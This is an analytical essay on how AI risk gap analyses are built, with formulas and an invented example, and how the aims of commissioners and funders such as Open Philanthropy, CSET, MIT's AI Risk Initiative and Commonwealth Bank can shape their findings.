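# Who commissions AI risk gap analyses and how their aims shape the findings

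## How a gap analysis works and where a commissioner's aims can enter

An AI risk gap analysis compares a list of risks from artificial intelligence (AI) with what institutions do about them, to identify the risks those institutions do not cover. The risks may range from biased hiring software to AI systems that escape human control, and the institutions may be legislatures, regulators, AI companies or research groups. Governments, advocacy groups, philanthropic funders, universities, industry bodies and audit firms order or produce these studies, usually to help decide where new laws, money or research should go.

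Gap analyses often reach different conclusions. One may report that the law neglects unemployment, another that it neglects catastrophic accidents, and a third that existing law already covers most of the risks it lists. Differences in method can explain some of this variation, as can differences in what the people behind each study hoped to get from it. These two causes are hard to separate because people's aims usually affect the findings through the choice of method.

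### Four parts and a formula

Every gap analysis needs a catalogue of risks to check and a corpus of laws, policies, papers or company practices to search. It also needs a coding rule, which a reader or a language model uses to decide how well each document covers each risk, and a threshold, the level of coverage below which a risk counts as a gap.

In symbols, let R be the catalogue, D the corpus and t the threshold. The coding rule gives each risk r and document d a score s(r, d), for instance 1 if the document covers the risk and 0 if it does not. Adding up the scores over all documents in D gives the coverage of the risk, C(r) = Σ s(r, d). The set of gaps, G, is then

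G = { r ∈ R : C(r) < t }

The gaps are the risks in the catalogue R whose coverage score in the corpus falls below the threshold. Some studies use the share of documents instead of the count, or average a graded score, but the formula works the same way. A risk left out of R cannot show up as a gap, however badly institutions neglect it. A trivial risk counts the same as a deadly one unless the author adds a measure of severity.

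*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) checks 684 federal documents, some enacted and some only proposed, against a catalogue of 24 risks. A language model scored each document on each risk, giving 1 if the document did not mention the risk, 2 if it mentioned the risk briefly without specific measures, and 3 ("good coverage") if it set out clear measures, typically in a paragraph or more. Hung and colleagues set no single threshold for coverage. They report how many documents mention each risk and how many of those go into detail, and they compare the attention each economic sector gets with experts' ratings of its vulnerability.

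### An invented example

Suppose an analyst checks ten AI policy documents for five risks. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that impose a detailed duty |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 8 | 5 |
| Privacy | 9 | 6 |
| Cyber misuse | 6 | 2 |
| Loss of control | 3 | 1 |
| Job loss | 2 | 0 |

If the analyst counts mentions and sets the threshold at 5, there are two gaps, loss of control and job loss. Counting duties with a threshold of 3 adds cyber misuse, because six documents mention it but only two impose duties related to it. A mention is weak evidence of real coverage, but it is easy to check, and an analyst could reasonably pick either rule.

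For the federal documents in Hung and colleagues' corpus, the number of gaps also depends on what counts as coverage. Suppose a risk is a gap if fewer than a tenth of the documents cover it. Ten of the 24 risks are then gaps if any mention counts, and twenty are gaps if only good coverage counts. Privacy, which 184 documents mention and 48 treat in detail, is one of the ten risks that are gaps only under the stricter standard.

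If the analyst leaves job loss out of the catalogue, perhaps because the labour ministry has its own study under way, one gap disappears from the findings. Omissions like this are ordinary. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gathered 65 published classifications of AI risk and sorted their contents into 24 categories. The fullest classification covered 19 categories, and the average was 8. Only 41% touched the category that includes automated jobs and growing inequality. It is normal to adopt one published taxonomy as the catalogue, but doing so rules out many possible gaps before the analyst reads any law.

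A third choice is which documents to include in the corpus. If the analyst adds five general labour laws that aren't about AI but impose duties on employers who cut jobs, job loss goes from 2 mentions to 7 and from 0 duties to 5. That clears both thresholds, and the gap closes. This result depends on the threshold being a count. If the analyst had instead required mentions in half of all documents, job loss would remain a gap at 7 out of 15, and cyber misuse would become one because its share would fall from 6 out of 10 to 6 out of 15. The choice of corpus also matters for Hung and colleagues, whose documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI law and policy at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. AGORA typically leaves out general laws that merely have implications for AI. Finance and health care show the widest mismatch between vulnerability and coverage in their results,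 and general law already regulates both sectors heavily.

Finally, the analyst might divide loss of control into three categories, say deception, resistance to shutdown and self-copying. Only three documents mention loss of control, so each new category can have at most three mentions, and all of them fall below 5. Under the mentions rule, the same documents now produce four gaps instead of two, and three of the four are about loss of control. Real taxonomies are also uneven. Slattery and colleagues divide AI safety failures into six categories and privacy and security into two, so a simple tally of gaps can reach six in the first field but only two in the second.

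An analyst could defend each of these choices in good faith, but could also make any of them to get a particular result, and readers cannot tell which happened from the finished table.

### Commissioner, funder, author and user

A gap analysis involves several roles. The commissioner decides to have the analysis done and sets its question. The funder pays for the analysis or for the general running of the organization that produces it. The author chooses or applies the method and writes the text. The user reads the result and acts on it or quotes it to others.

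One body can fill several roles. A ministry that orders a study from a university is its commissioner and funder, and often its main user. Franklin both set the question and did the scoring for *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (2026), which scored 21 laws, frameworks and company policies against 29 risks to see how well they covered them. A foundation that gives a research group an unrestricted grant may be only a funder, with no say in which studies the group does.

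These roles matter because the people in them can have different aims, even inside one organisation. In *Evaluation under contract*, LSE GV314 Group and Page (2014) surveyed 205 academics who had done research for the British government, most of it evaluating policy. Several distinguished between the officials managing the research, who tended to protect its integrity, and those in charge of the policy, who had more to lose from a negative evaluation.

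### Seven points of entry

A commissioner's aims can influence the decision to do a gap analysis, its scope, taxonomy, coding and choice of experts, the wording of its conclusions, and its publication. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guideline on what medical researchers should disclose, notes examples of undue influence by governments and non-profit organisations as well as commercial sponsors.

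The early points probably matter most. In the British survey, half of the reports supported the policy under study when the government alone had set the research questions, compared with 57% when the government and the researchers had set them together and 23% when the researchers had set them. Later pressure had much less effect. Academics who complained of too much contact with officials during the work were no more likely to write a supportive report than those who found the contact about right. These are the academics' own accounts, and they have reputations to protect. Departments may also have set precise questions mainly for programmes that were going well. Still, the pattern fits the formula, since the catalogue, the corpus and the threshold are already in place by the time anyone argues over the wording of the draft.

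A commissioner's aims can affect whether a study is done at all. Of the British academics, 49% disagreed that government is often prepared to commission research that might expose shortcomings in its policies, and 31% agreed. Industry can also steer attention this way. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, a survey of research projects sponsored by food companies found that 40% were on lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and 10% were on highly processed food. Each of those projects may have been sound. The bias comes from the studies that nobody commissioned, and a reader cannot detect it from the published ones.

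A commissioner can influence the findings of a gap analysis through the choice of documents to search. A campaigner for a new AI law has a reason to search only AI-specific documents, which makes existing law appear to have more gaps, while a company that opposes the new law has a reason to add consumer, labour and product-safety law, which makes the gaps appear fewer. One academic in the British survey described civil servants doing something similar with case studies, changing the whole sample so that it was more likely to include people sympathetic to the policy.

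Experts write most risk taxonomies, and they write them from their own perspectives. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) cites earlier research finding that expert taxonomies may carry inadvertent biases and may represent international views of AI harms poorly. A commissioner most interested in one risk can specify a taxonomy that divides it into many categories, or accept one that already does.

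When coders score how well documents cover each risk, strict coders find more gaps than lenient ones. Franklin states a preference for undercounting coverage, so a hopeful phrase in a preamble earns at most 1 point out of 3. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which produced the scores that Hung and colleagues use, reports that its language model has the opposite tendency and sometimes credits a document with covering a risk merely because the text contains governance-related language. These tendencies need not have anything to do with a sponsor, but a commissioner who can choose between the two methods can guess which will find more gaps.

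**Choice of experts.** Many analyses ask experts which risks are serious, then judge coverage against their answers. The vulnerability ratings in Hung and colleagues' study come from a survey of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which acknowledges that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more about it than other experts do. Whoever decides which experts to invite has some influence over how large the gaps will look.

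**Wording of conclusions.** Hung and colleagues write that thin coverage in the documents they reviewed does not necessarily mean inadequate governance. A summary that omits this caveat makes a much bigger claim from the same data. Commissioners do press on wording. Among the British academics, 52% said the government had asked for at least one substantial change to their draft. Most of those asked reached a compromise, and many said they gave way on phrasing but not on findings. The compromises did not make the reports clearly more favourable.

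A commissioner who dislikes a finished study can withhold it. In late 2024, invited testers attacked AI systems to expose their weaknesses, and reportedly found some risk categories of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) too vague to be useful. Their report never came out. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the motive was to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST declined to comment. A 2025 blog post by one of the testers, *unofficial publication*, confirms that the report was not published but does not confirm the motive.

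Research can go unpublished because of disorder rather than a wish to hide it. Sir Stephen Sedley, a former appeal judge, looked into British government research at the request of the campaign group Sense about Science. *Publish research promptly, not when it suits you, ministers told* (Times Higher Education, 2016) reports that he found widespread delays for political reasons but no recent evidence that departments had buried studies for good. The government was spending around £2.5 billion a year on research for policy but did not know how many studies it had commissioned, Sedley found in *Missing evidence*. In *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy*, Rutter blamed most of the missing work on disorder.

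### Slanting and honest selection

Aims can affect the findings at any of these points in two ways. The first is slanting, in which someone makes a choice because of the result it will give and presents it as if the evidence required it. One academic in the British survey recalled the department more or less saying at the start that the purpose was to show that a programme was cost-effective. The second is honest selection, in which people who already hold a view choose the questions and methods that seem right to them, or a funder chooses those people. The results then favour that view even though nobody has distorted anything.

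A commissioner can influence findings by choosing researchers who already sincerely hold a favourable view. The clearest account of this comes from medicine. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a disagreement among cardiologists around 1980 over how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and others measured whether the irregular beats stopped, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. The manufacturers hired Morganroth because he already favoured this measure, and they funded others who agreed with him. With the money, these researchers published more, wrote textbooks and sat on official panels, and their measure gradually became the standard one. A large trial then showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death.

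Holman and Bruner also built a simulation to answer the suspicion that funding must have swayed the researchers at least unconsciously. Its 20 scientists learn from evidence by the rules of probability and ignore who funds them. They use different methods, some of which favor the worse of two treatments. A company gives extra resources to scientists who use those methods, which lets them run more trials, and newcomers tend to copy the methods of the most productive scientists. The more the company spends, the less often the community settles on the better treatment. If all the scientists start with the same method, the company cannot select among them and its money does no harm.

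Gap analyses can draw on many ways of classifying AI risks, as the 65 classifications in Slattery and colleagues' collection show. A foundation that worries about loss of control could fund an author who already splits that category in three, so it would not need to ask for the split.

Selection can also happen without a funder. Migineishvili and Reinecke work in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use and live with computers. In *Regulating AI* (2026), they compared reports by 18 US state AI committees with an established taxonomy of AI risks and found that the reports often omit the broader social and technical concerns that their own field emphasises. There is no sign that they slanted the findings. Specialists notice when what they study is missing, and they may well be the only people placed to notice it.

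The evidence that researchers' convictions explain their odd results is weaker than it looks. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, re-examined an experiment in which 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration lowers public support for welfare programmes. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Borjas and Breznau concluded that teams in favour of immigration had chosen designs that led to more positive estimates, and teams against it had chosen designs that led to more negative ones. But Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, traced the link to a coding error that had in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams. Once they corrected the error, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. The teams'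 estimates still varied widely, so defensible choices can produce very different findings whether or not researchers' opinions influence those choices.

Everybody has a view, but Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, give two reasons to single out commissioners and funders. First, a sponsor's bias runs in a consistent direction, whereas researchers with strong convictions turn up on both sides of a question. Second, a sponsor can spread its view across a whole field, while a lone author affects only a few papers. Bero and Grundy add that a sponsored study can meet high standards of method and still favour the sponsor through how it frames its question, a pattern for which there is a good deal of statistical evidence in medicine.

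A finding that suits its sponsor may still be true. Advocacy groups often form because their founders saw a real problem that others were ignoring, and a department may order an evaluation of a programme it has good reason to think works. LSE GV314 Group and Page make the same point about the supportive reports in their study, some of which would have been supportive without any pressure. A sponsor's motive is a reason to check a finding, which a reader can do by changing the analyst's choices one at a time. In the invented example, loss of control falls below the threshold whether the analyst counts mentions or duties, and including the labour laws doesn't change that. This finding describes the documents correctly even if a campaign group paid for it. The claim that three of the four gaps concern loss of control, however, depends entirely on the split. Job loss is a gap only if labour law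 is left out of the corpus, and cyber misuse is a gap only if a mention is not enough to count as coverage.

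## What funding records and mandates show about who pays

The title page of a gap analysis may not show who paid for it. A study can carry a university's name while a foundation or a bank funds it and other organisations employ some of its authors. Most of the evidence of who pays comes from grant databases, funding statements in papers, press releases and the mandates of official inquiries.

Each kind of commissioner tends to ask its own question and to want something from the answer. The entries below are rough expectations based on each body's purpose, and individual studies often don't fit them.

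| Commissioner | Usual question | Intended reader | What it gains from a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic funder | Which serious risks get too little attention? | Policymakers, other donors | A case for its chosen cause |
| Advocacy group | What does the law fail to cover? | Legislators, the press | Support for a law it proposes |
| University or think tank | What do existing documents cover? | Officials, researchers | Citations, influence, further grants |
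| Industry body | Does existing law already cover this? | Regulators, legislators | An argument against new duties for members |
| Audit or software firm | Which risks must a client control? | Compliance staff | Demand for its services |
| Government | Does policy need to change? | Ministers, officials | Grounds for acting or for waiting |

Government inquiries are the easiest to trace because governments usually publish their terms of reference, the written instructions that set an inquiry's question, limits and deadline. Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, examined AI regulation under such terms. Industry reviews are harder to trace because trade associations are funded largely by members' fees, so there may be no separate grant or contract for a review of AI policy.

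### Open Philanthropy and MIT

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, publishes the size and purpose of many of its grants, so its funding is easier to trace. It advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, which provides much of the money. Coefficient Giving describes its AI safety grants as a way to reduce worst-case risks from advanced AI. It is also trying to persuade other donors to fund this work, and a study that finds these risks neglected helps it do so.

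At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the money went to research led by Neil Thompson, who studies the economics of computing. The largest grant, $13,277,348 over four years, dates from March 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2022)*. Another $2,911,324 followed in July 2023, also over four years, according to Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2023)*. In 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended another $3.6 million. The three total about $19.8 million and share the stated purpose of modeling the trends and impacts of AI and computing. The grant descriptions don't mention listing AI risks or comparing them with laws.

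The 2022 grant did, however, create the lab where that work now happens. Thompson planned to use the grant to launch a research group called FutureTech, according to MIT CSAIL's *Thompson receives grant, launches FutureTech Research Project*, and FutureTech is now home to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The Initiative maintains the catalogue of 24 risks and produced the scores that Hung and colleagues use. A grant for economic modelling can pay for hiring and build the reputation that a later project depends on, but that doesn't show that the grant paid for the later project.

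Slattery and colleagues acknowledge Coefficient Giving as the funder of the AI Risk Repository and state that it had no role in the design, collection, analysis, interpretation or reporting of the data. In the acknowledgement, they do not give the amount or say whether the money came from one of Thompson's grants.

The funding of the AI Risk Index, a related project on how influential organisations respond to AI risks, is less clear. The University of Queensland's *AI Risk Index* describes it as a subaward from MIT for 2024 to 2027, meaning that MIT passed on part of an award it had received. The page doesn't give the amount or name the original funder. MIT FutureTech lists six funders: Open Philanthropy, the National Science Foundation, the consultancy Accenture, IBM, a joint AI programme of MIT and the US Air Force, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which does defence research. Any or none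 of them may have paid for the Index. In 2025, MIT also sought new money through a form inviting "funding partnerships" for the Index and the Repository. The same form invited outsiders to become expert reviewers or to help guide strategy as advisers.

People who share the funder's worries have criticised the MIT grants. One critic complained online that Thompson's papers on the costs of deep learning and computer vision did little to prevent an AI catastrophe, and that the grants were far too large for what they produced. Peter Slattery, who disclosed his own ties to the lab, replied that the grants were for modelling trends, not for AI safety. He added that much of the work had yet to appear because the money was to be spent over several years, and that Open Philanthropy had not funded the papers the critic cited. The grant descriptions give both sides some support on what kind of grants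 these were, since the stated purpose is modelling but Open Philanthropy files them under potential risks from advanced AI.

The complaint was that the lab did too little for the funder's cause. This is some evidence that the grants had not bought convenient conclusions, but the complaint was about economics papers, so it is little evidence either way about the risk catalogue.

### The think tank and the charity

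Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) depends far more heavily on the same funder. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to launch it in January 2019, $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million in August 2021, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. These grants total $101.9 million. CSET calls Open Philanthropy its main funder and puts its total funds for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million, after a $42 million increase. That increase doesn't quite match either later grant, but the totals agree. CSET also thanks the Hewlett Foundation, a network of universities and Georgetown itself for their support.

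CSET runs AGORA, the archive from which Hung and colleagues took their documents. CSET's main funder also paid for the catalogue used in that study. CSET has since brought the MIT team into a group of universities that will expand AGORA, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts, based its severity scale partly on a CSET framework for classifying harm.

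Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for choosing CSET are a fair example of a funder honestly selecting people who share its outlook. It thought that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents and arms races. It praised CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, as "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies", and warned that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. Dewey Murdick had replaced him by the time CSET announced the increase in funding, so Open Philanthropy had continued its support after Matheny's departure. Murdick said the funding let researchers pursue the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables. This gives researchers real freedom in their daily work, but the funder gives up little by granting it because it has already chosen people who share its outlook.

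In 2019 Open Philanthropy worried that heavy regulation of AI might be premature and harmful. It listed as a risk of its grant to CSET that the center could prompt such regulation by drawing attention to AI and security, though it believed CSET shared its caution. A funder with that worry might not welcome a long list of legal gaps. Open Philanthropy's view may have changed since, but the example shows how hard it is to predict from a funder's general cause which findings it would like.

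The third recipient, Good Ancestors, is an Australian charity that campaigns for policies against catastrophic risks and has surveyed experts on how well Australian institutions manage threats from AI. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to it, worth $582,000 over two years, to support its policy advocacy. Both the funder and the charity are open that the money is for persuasion. In a public appeal for donations, Good Ancestors says it spends about 80% of its effort on AI safety and has begun to do its own research "both for direct impact and to boost credibility". It describes this research as part of a strategy that also includes media work and meetings with ministers.

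In the same appeal, Good Ancestors says it doesn't want more than half its funding to come from a single donor. The Open Philanthropy grants average $291,000 a year, so the charity would need at least that much from other donors to stay within this limit. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, paid for some of the charity's research on new AI risks, and a private grant programme called ACX Grants has also contributed. Good Ancestors gives no accounts to show whether it meets its preference. The limit also helps with fundraising, because the charity can tell small donors that each dollar they give "unlocks" more from larger ones.

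A limit of this kind makes it easier to refuse a big donor, because losing that donor would cost the charity at most half its income. It has less effect on who chooses to donate, so a charity can still have a dozen donors who all give because they fear catastrophic risks from AI, and hear the same view from each.

### Company money

The AI Risk Initiative has taken money from a bank as well as a foundation. Commonwealth Bank of Australia supported the survey of 272 experts and *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which checked whether 200 of the world's largest companies publicly acknowledge AI risks. Both papers have the same funding statement, in which the researchers say that the bank reviewed the study design but had no influence on how they gathered, analysed, interpreted or reported the data. For the Repository, the researchers said the funder had no role in the design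 either. The difference matters because researchers settle a study's scope and questions at the design stage. In the bank-funded papers' statement, they don't say what the bank commented on or whether anything changed as a result.

The bank did not shape the list of risks, at least, because the list came out in 2024 and Commonwealth Bank (2025) announced its collaboration with MIT only in July 2025. According to the announcement, the bank's own behavioural science team would lead the first project, on how organisations respond to AI risks, in collaboration with Thompson and an MIT colleague. That sounds like a larger role for the bank than the papers describe. Everyone who wrote the company study works at MIT or the University of Queensland, as does the core team behind the expert survey. Perhaps the plan changed, or the announcement also covered other work.

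Commonwealth Bank says it wants, among other things, to develop better strategies for risk and productivity and to "further strengthen its AI advocacy". In March 2025 it also announced an investment in Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and an expanded partnership with the company (Commonwealth Bank, 2025).

It is hard to say which results would please such a sponsor. A bank that wants to be known for responsible AI gains if other large companies look careless. But Saeri and colleagues propose that all large financial institutions report on AI-enabled cyber threats and AI fraud, which would mean more work for the bank. They disclose that their study also includes companies that fund the lab. IBM is one of them, but even if the coders had favoured it, that could have changed the headline figures for the 100 largest companies by at most one percentage point.

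Readers of the news coverage might never learn of the bank's part. The acknowledgements in the University of Queensland's press release on the expert survey, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), name five core researchers and their two institutions but not the bank. According to the release, answers were anonymous and reported only in aggregate, which limited how much individual interests could influence the results. Averaging does limit the effect of one expert in 272 who exaggerates a risk to help an employer, but it doesn't remove a bias that most of the panel shares.

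Software and testing firms can benefit from the catalogue without paying for it. Credo AI sells software that helps companies manage AI risks and comply with AI rules. In a testimonial published by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, Ian Eisenberg, Credo AI's head of AI, says the firm built its Harmonized Controls Framework partly on the catalogue and a companion taxonomy of measures that reduce risk. The framework connects more than 100 regulations with more than 80 risk scenarios. There is no sign that Credo AI paid for the catalogue, which MIT gives away. But a firm of this kind benefits when an authoritative public list of risks is long, because clients may want help with each extra risk.

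Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) built the companion taxonomy in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* from 831 measures in 13 published documents, and 42 of those measures came from a framework by Eisenberg, Credo AI's head of AI. Credo AI could then cite a university taxonomy as a foundation for its product when a small part of that taxonomy had come from its own employee.

James Dao and Soroush Pour, who co-wrote the Repository, work for Harmony Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems for risks. They declared this as a potential conflict of interest. The contributions list credits them with supervision and reviewing the text, and credits others with collecting and analysing the data, so they had limited opportunity to skew the coding towards risks their employer tests for.

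Corporate funding is probably harder to see than these examples suggest. Open Philanthropy published a figure for each grant described here, but Commonwealth Bank announced its collaboration with MIT without one, and FutureTech names Accenture and IBM as funders without saying how much they gave. The published amounts therefore include a great deal of philanthropic money and almost no corporate money, partly because of who publishes figures.

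### The same people in several places

People as well as money link these bodies. Helen Toner advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI at Open Philanthropy before she joined CSET's founding team as director of strategy. Emily Grundy, who co-wrote the Repository, moved from MIT to Good Ancestors, which says that recent grants allowed it to recruit her. Two CSET analysts, Mina Narayanan and Adrian Thinnyun, collaborate with the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Peter Wallich, an adviser to the initiative, used to work at the UK AI Security Institute. Bosco Hung and Angelica Chowdhury, lead authors on the map of federal documents, joined the project through a mentoring programme for students of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

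Risto Uuk, another co-author of the Repository, works for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. The title page lists his affiliation, but the declaration of interests covers only the two Harmony Intelligence employees. This follows the usual practice in science, which treats a job with a company as a conflict but normally not a job with a campaign group. Bero and Grundy would defend treating convictions differently from money, but a campaign group also has a financial interest, because its income depends on its cause.

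Since 2023, journalists have asked whether philanthropists who fear extreme risks from AI have gained too much influence over policy through the think tanks and advisers they fund. A large part of that worry is that staff move into government. CSET had already counted such moves as a success when it announced its increased funding, noting that former staff were working for the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress, and that preparing people for such posts was one of its goals. CSET describes its work as nonpartisan and points out that think tanks of different political leanings, including the Brookings Institution and the American Enterprise Institute, have cited it. These citations are decent evidence that the work is useful, but they don't establish whether a different funder would have had CSET work on other questions.

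Much of this overlap may arise because few people know both AI and public policy well, so the same people work on many of the projects. The overlap still affects how much weight to give to agreement between studies. Of the 831 measures in the MIT taxonomy of mitigations, 87 came from a Future of Life Institute index, 28 from a paper led by Uuk and 15 from a paper led by Stephen Casper, who also co-wrote the Repository. With Eisenberg's 42, that makes 172, about a fifth of the total. If the taxonomy and one of these documents agree that a measure is important, they should not be counted as fully independent sources.

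### An interest is not yet an effect

Funding records establish that a sponsor had an interest in a study, but not that the interest changed a finding. Showing that would require knowing what the same researchers would have done with a different funder, which no grant database can reveal. Statements that a funder had no role are useful, but they come from the people who received the money, and they cover conduct during the study, not the funder's earlier choice of whom to support.

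The AI Risk Repository shows how hard it can be to tell whether a funder influenced the findings. Slattery and colleagues started from a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas but none for the safety of AI systems themselves. They added a seventh area to cover it. This area includes AI systems that pursue their own goals against human wishes and systems with dangerous capabilities, which are among the worst-case risks that worry Coefficient Giving. The researchers explain that many of the risks they had collected did not fit the older taxonomy, and more than three quarters of the documents they reviewed touch on the new area. A sceptic might see the funder's influence in the addition, but the data are public, so anyone can check.

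Two of the six categories within that area are harder to judge. One covers the welfare and rights of AI systems, which appears in 3% of the documents, and the other covers risks from many AI systems interacting, which appears in 7%. By giving each its own category, the researchers increased the number of safety gaps that later studies could count. They may have wanted somewhere to put uncommon risks, and they argue that neglected topics deserve more attention. A funder concerned about advanced AI would probably have welcomed both categories too, but the funding record doesn't show whether a funder influenced the choice or even knew about it.

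## Studies that code laws and policies against a risk catalogue

One way to test for a sponsor's influence is to compare a study's findings with those the sponsor would have preferred. The AI governance map that the MIT AI Risk Initiative makes with CSET suits this test well because its data are public and its makers have admitted several errors. Coefficient Giving, which paid for the risk catalogue and is CSET's main funder, has also said publicly which AI risks it worries about.

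### How the map works

The MIT team released its risk catalogue, the AI Risk Repository, in August 2024, before the studies that code laws and policies against it. At release it held more than 700 risks in 23 categories, according to FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance*. Neil Thompson described it as part of a larger effort to find gaps in current responses to AI risk. The first gaps it revealed were in other lists of risks, which on average covered only about a third of its categories. The catalogue now has 24 categories.

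*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) tried out the catalogue on more than 950 documents from the AGORA archive. The researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, as CSET reports, and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest. Six documents is a small sample for judging accuracy, and a systematic check is still under way. An April 2026 update raised the total to more than 1,000 documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026).

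The pilot scored coverage on a five-point scale. The MIT team later replaced it with the more reliable three-point scale that Hung and colleagues use, and rewrote the model's instructions to reduce overconfident scoring, according to learnbydoingwithsteven's summary of the update, in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative gives these as the risks that the most and the fewest documents cover:

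| Most covered, from the top | Least covered, from the bottom |
|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Multi-agent risks |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Compromise of privacy | Power centralisation |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

Governance failure means regulation that is inadequate or can't keep pace with AI. Multi-agent risks arise when several AI systems interact, for instance by colluding or passing errors from one to the next. The devaluation of human effort happens when AI can produce art, writing or code so easily that people who make a living from such work are worse off.

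Coverage drops steeply in the counts by Hung and colleagues for 684 federal documents, roughly two thirds of the corpus. Security weaknesses appear in 332 documents, environmental harm in 38 and AI welfare in none.

### What the corpus counts and what it leaves out

AGORA aims to include every federal law and regulation on AI since 2020, whether enacted or only proposed, but its staff collect state and foreign documents ad hoc. The CSET team that runs the archive says in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* that it has concentrated on important documents and on sets "of particular interest to current AGORA stakeholders". An interested party could influence the corpus this way, but it would have little room to do so with federal documents because the archive tries to include them all.

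The federal emphasis matters because states do much of the lawmaking on AI in the United States. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,804 AI bills for Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns for civil rights. Only 240 of the bills were federal. State legislators introduced 497 of the 542 bills on deepfakes and other AI-generated content. A map dominated by federal documents will miss most of that activity, and could show a gap in federal rules on a risk that several states already regulate.

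Counting proposals has a different effect, because nearly all of them fail. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) found 558 AI-related bills in the six Congresses since 2015, of which 14 became law. Enacted documents make up a much larger share of AGORA. According to learnbydoingwithsteven, 44% of the binding-law documents in the map are in force, 12% pending and 43% defunct, which presumably includes both bills that died and laws that lapsed.

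Part of the difference comes from how AGORA defines a document. Congress passes a huge defence act every year with AI provisions scattered through it, and AGORA's staff split each act into many separate documents. For example, a section of the 2024 act on the logistics of refuelling aircraft in flight has its own entry, so a simple count gives it the same weight as a major executive order. Using this method, CSET counts 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, about ten times the figure that Le and colleagues give for a longer period. The two teams may also define an AI-related law differently.

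This probably helps explain the top of the ranking. National security appears in 415 of the 684 federal documents and finance in only 93. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* attributes the prominence of military uses to the many provisions from defence acts. An armed force that buys AI needs it to be secure and reliable, so a corpus full of military provisions will tend to score well on security and robustness, whatever legislators think about AI in general.

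AGORA excludes general laws, so the archive leaves out the Civil Rights Act of 1964, securities regulation and the law of negligence. It would include federal guidance applying the Civil Rights Act to discriminatory AI. The exclusion is sensible because, as the Emerging Technology Observatory explains, the set of general laws that might affect AI has no clear limit, and people could argue over each one. The Observatory also warns users that analysing the archive can't replace a careful study of the rules for a particular sector or group.

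The exclusion affects some categories far more than others. Competition law bears on the concentration of power, copyright on the devaluation of creative work, and environmental law on the emissions of the power stations that supply data centres. These laws can apply to AI without naming it, so the rules missing for three of the five least covered risks may exist outside the corpus. General law covers the welfare of AI systems much less, and probably also how they interact, so a wider search would be less likely to fill those two gaps.

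### One result, two explanations

The oddest entry in the ranking is governance failure, for which 107 federal documents received the top score, more than for any other risk. Under the scoring instructions that Hung and colleagues reproduce, a document should count only if it describes how a governance structure might fail, not merely because it sets one up. Federal lawmakers are unlikely to have written more detailed provisions on the failure of regulation than on security or privacy. The model probably gave high scores for phrases such as "risk management", which appear in many documents about AI policy.

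The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledged this problem on an older results page, *AI Governance Map*, in a note saying that the model's interpretation of governance failure was not accurate enough for its high ranking to be used. The current page has only a general warning about governance-related language and doesn't name the category. The newer scale and instructions may have reduced the error, but readers of the current page are more likely to accept the ranking, and Hung and colleagues list governance among the better-covered risks in their abstract.

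Both pages list the same ten risks in the same order, but they explain the pattern differently. On the older page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative took the pattern to suggest that legislators were willing to support model safety "rather than focusing on human centered risks". It gave AI welfare as an example of a human-centred risk, which is odd because that category concerns the interests of machines. It added that the gaps might exist only because AI was a new subject for legislation.

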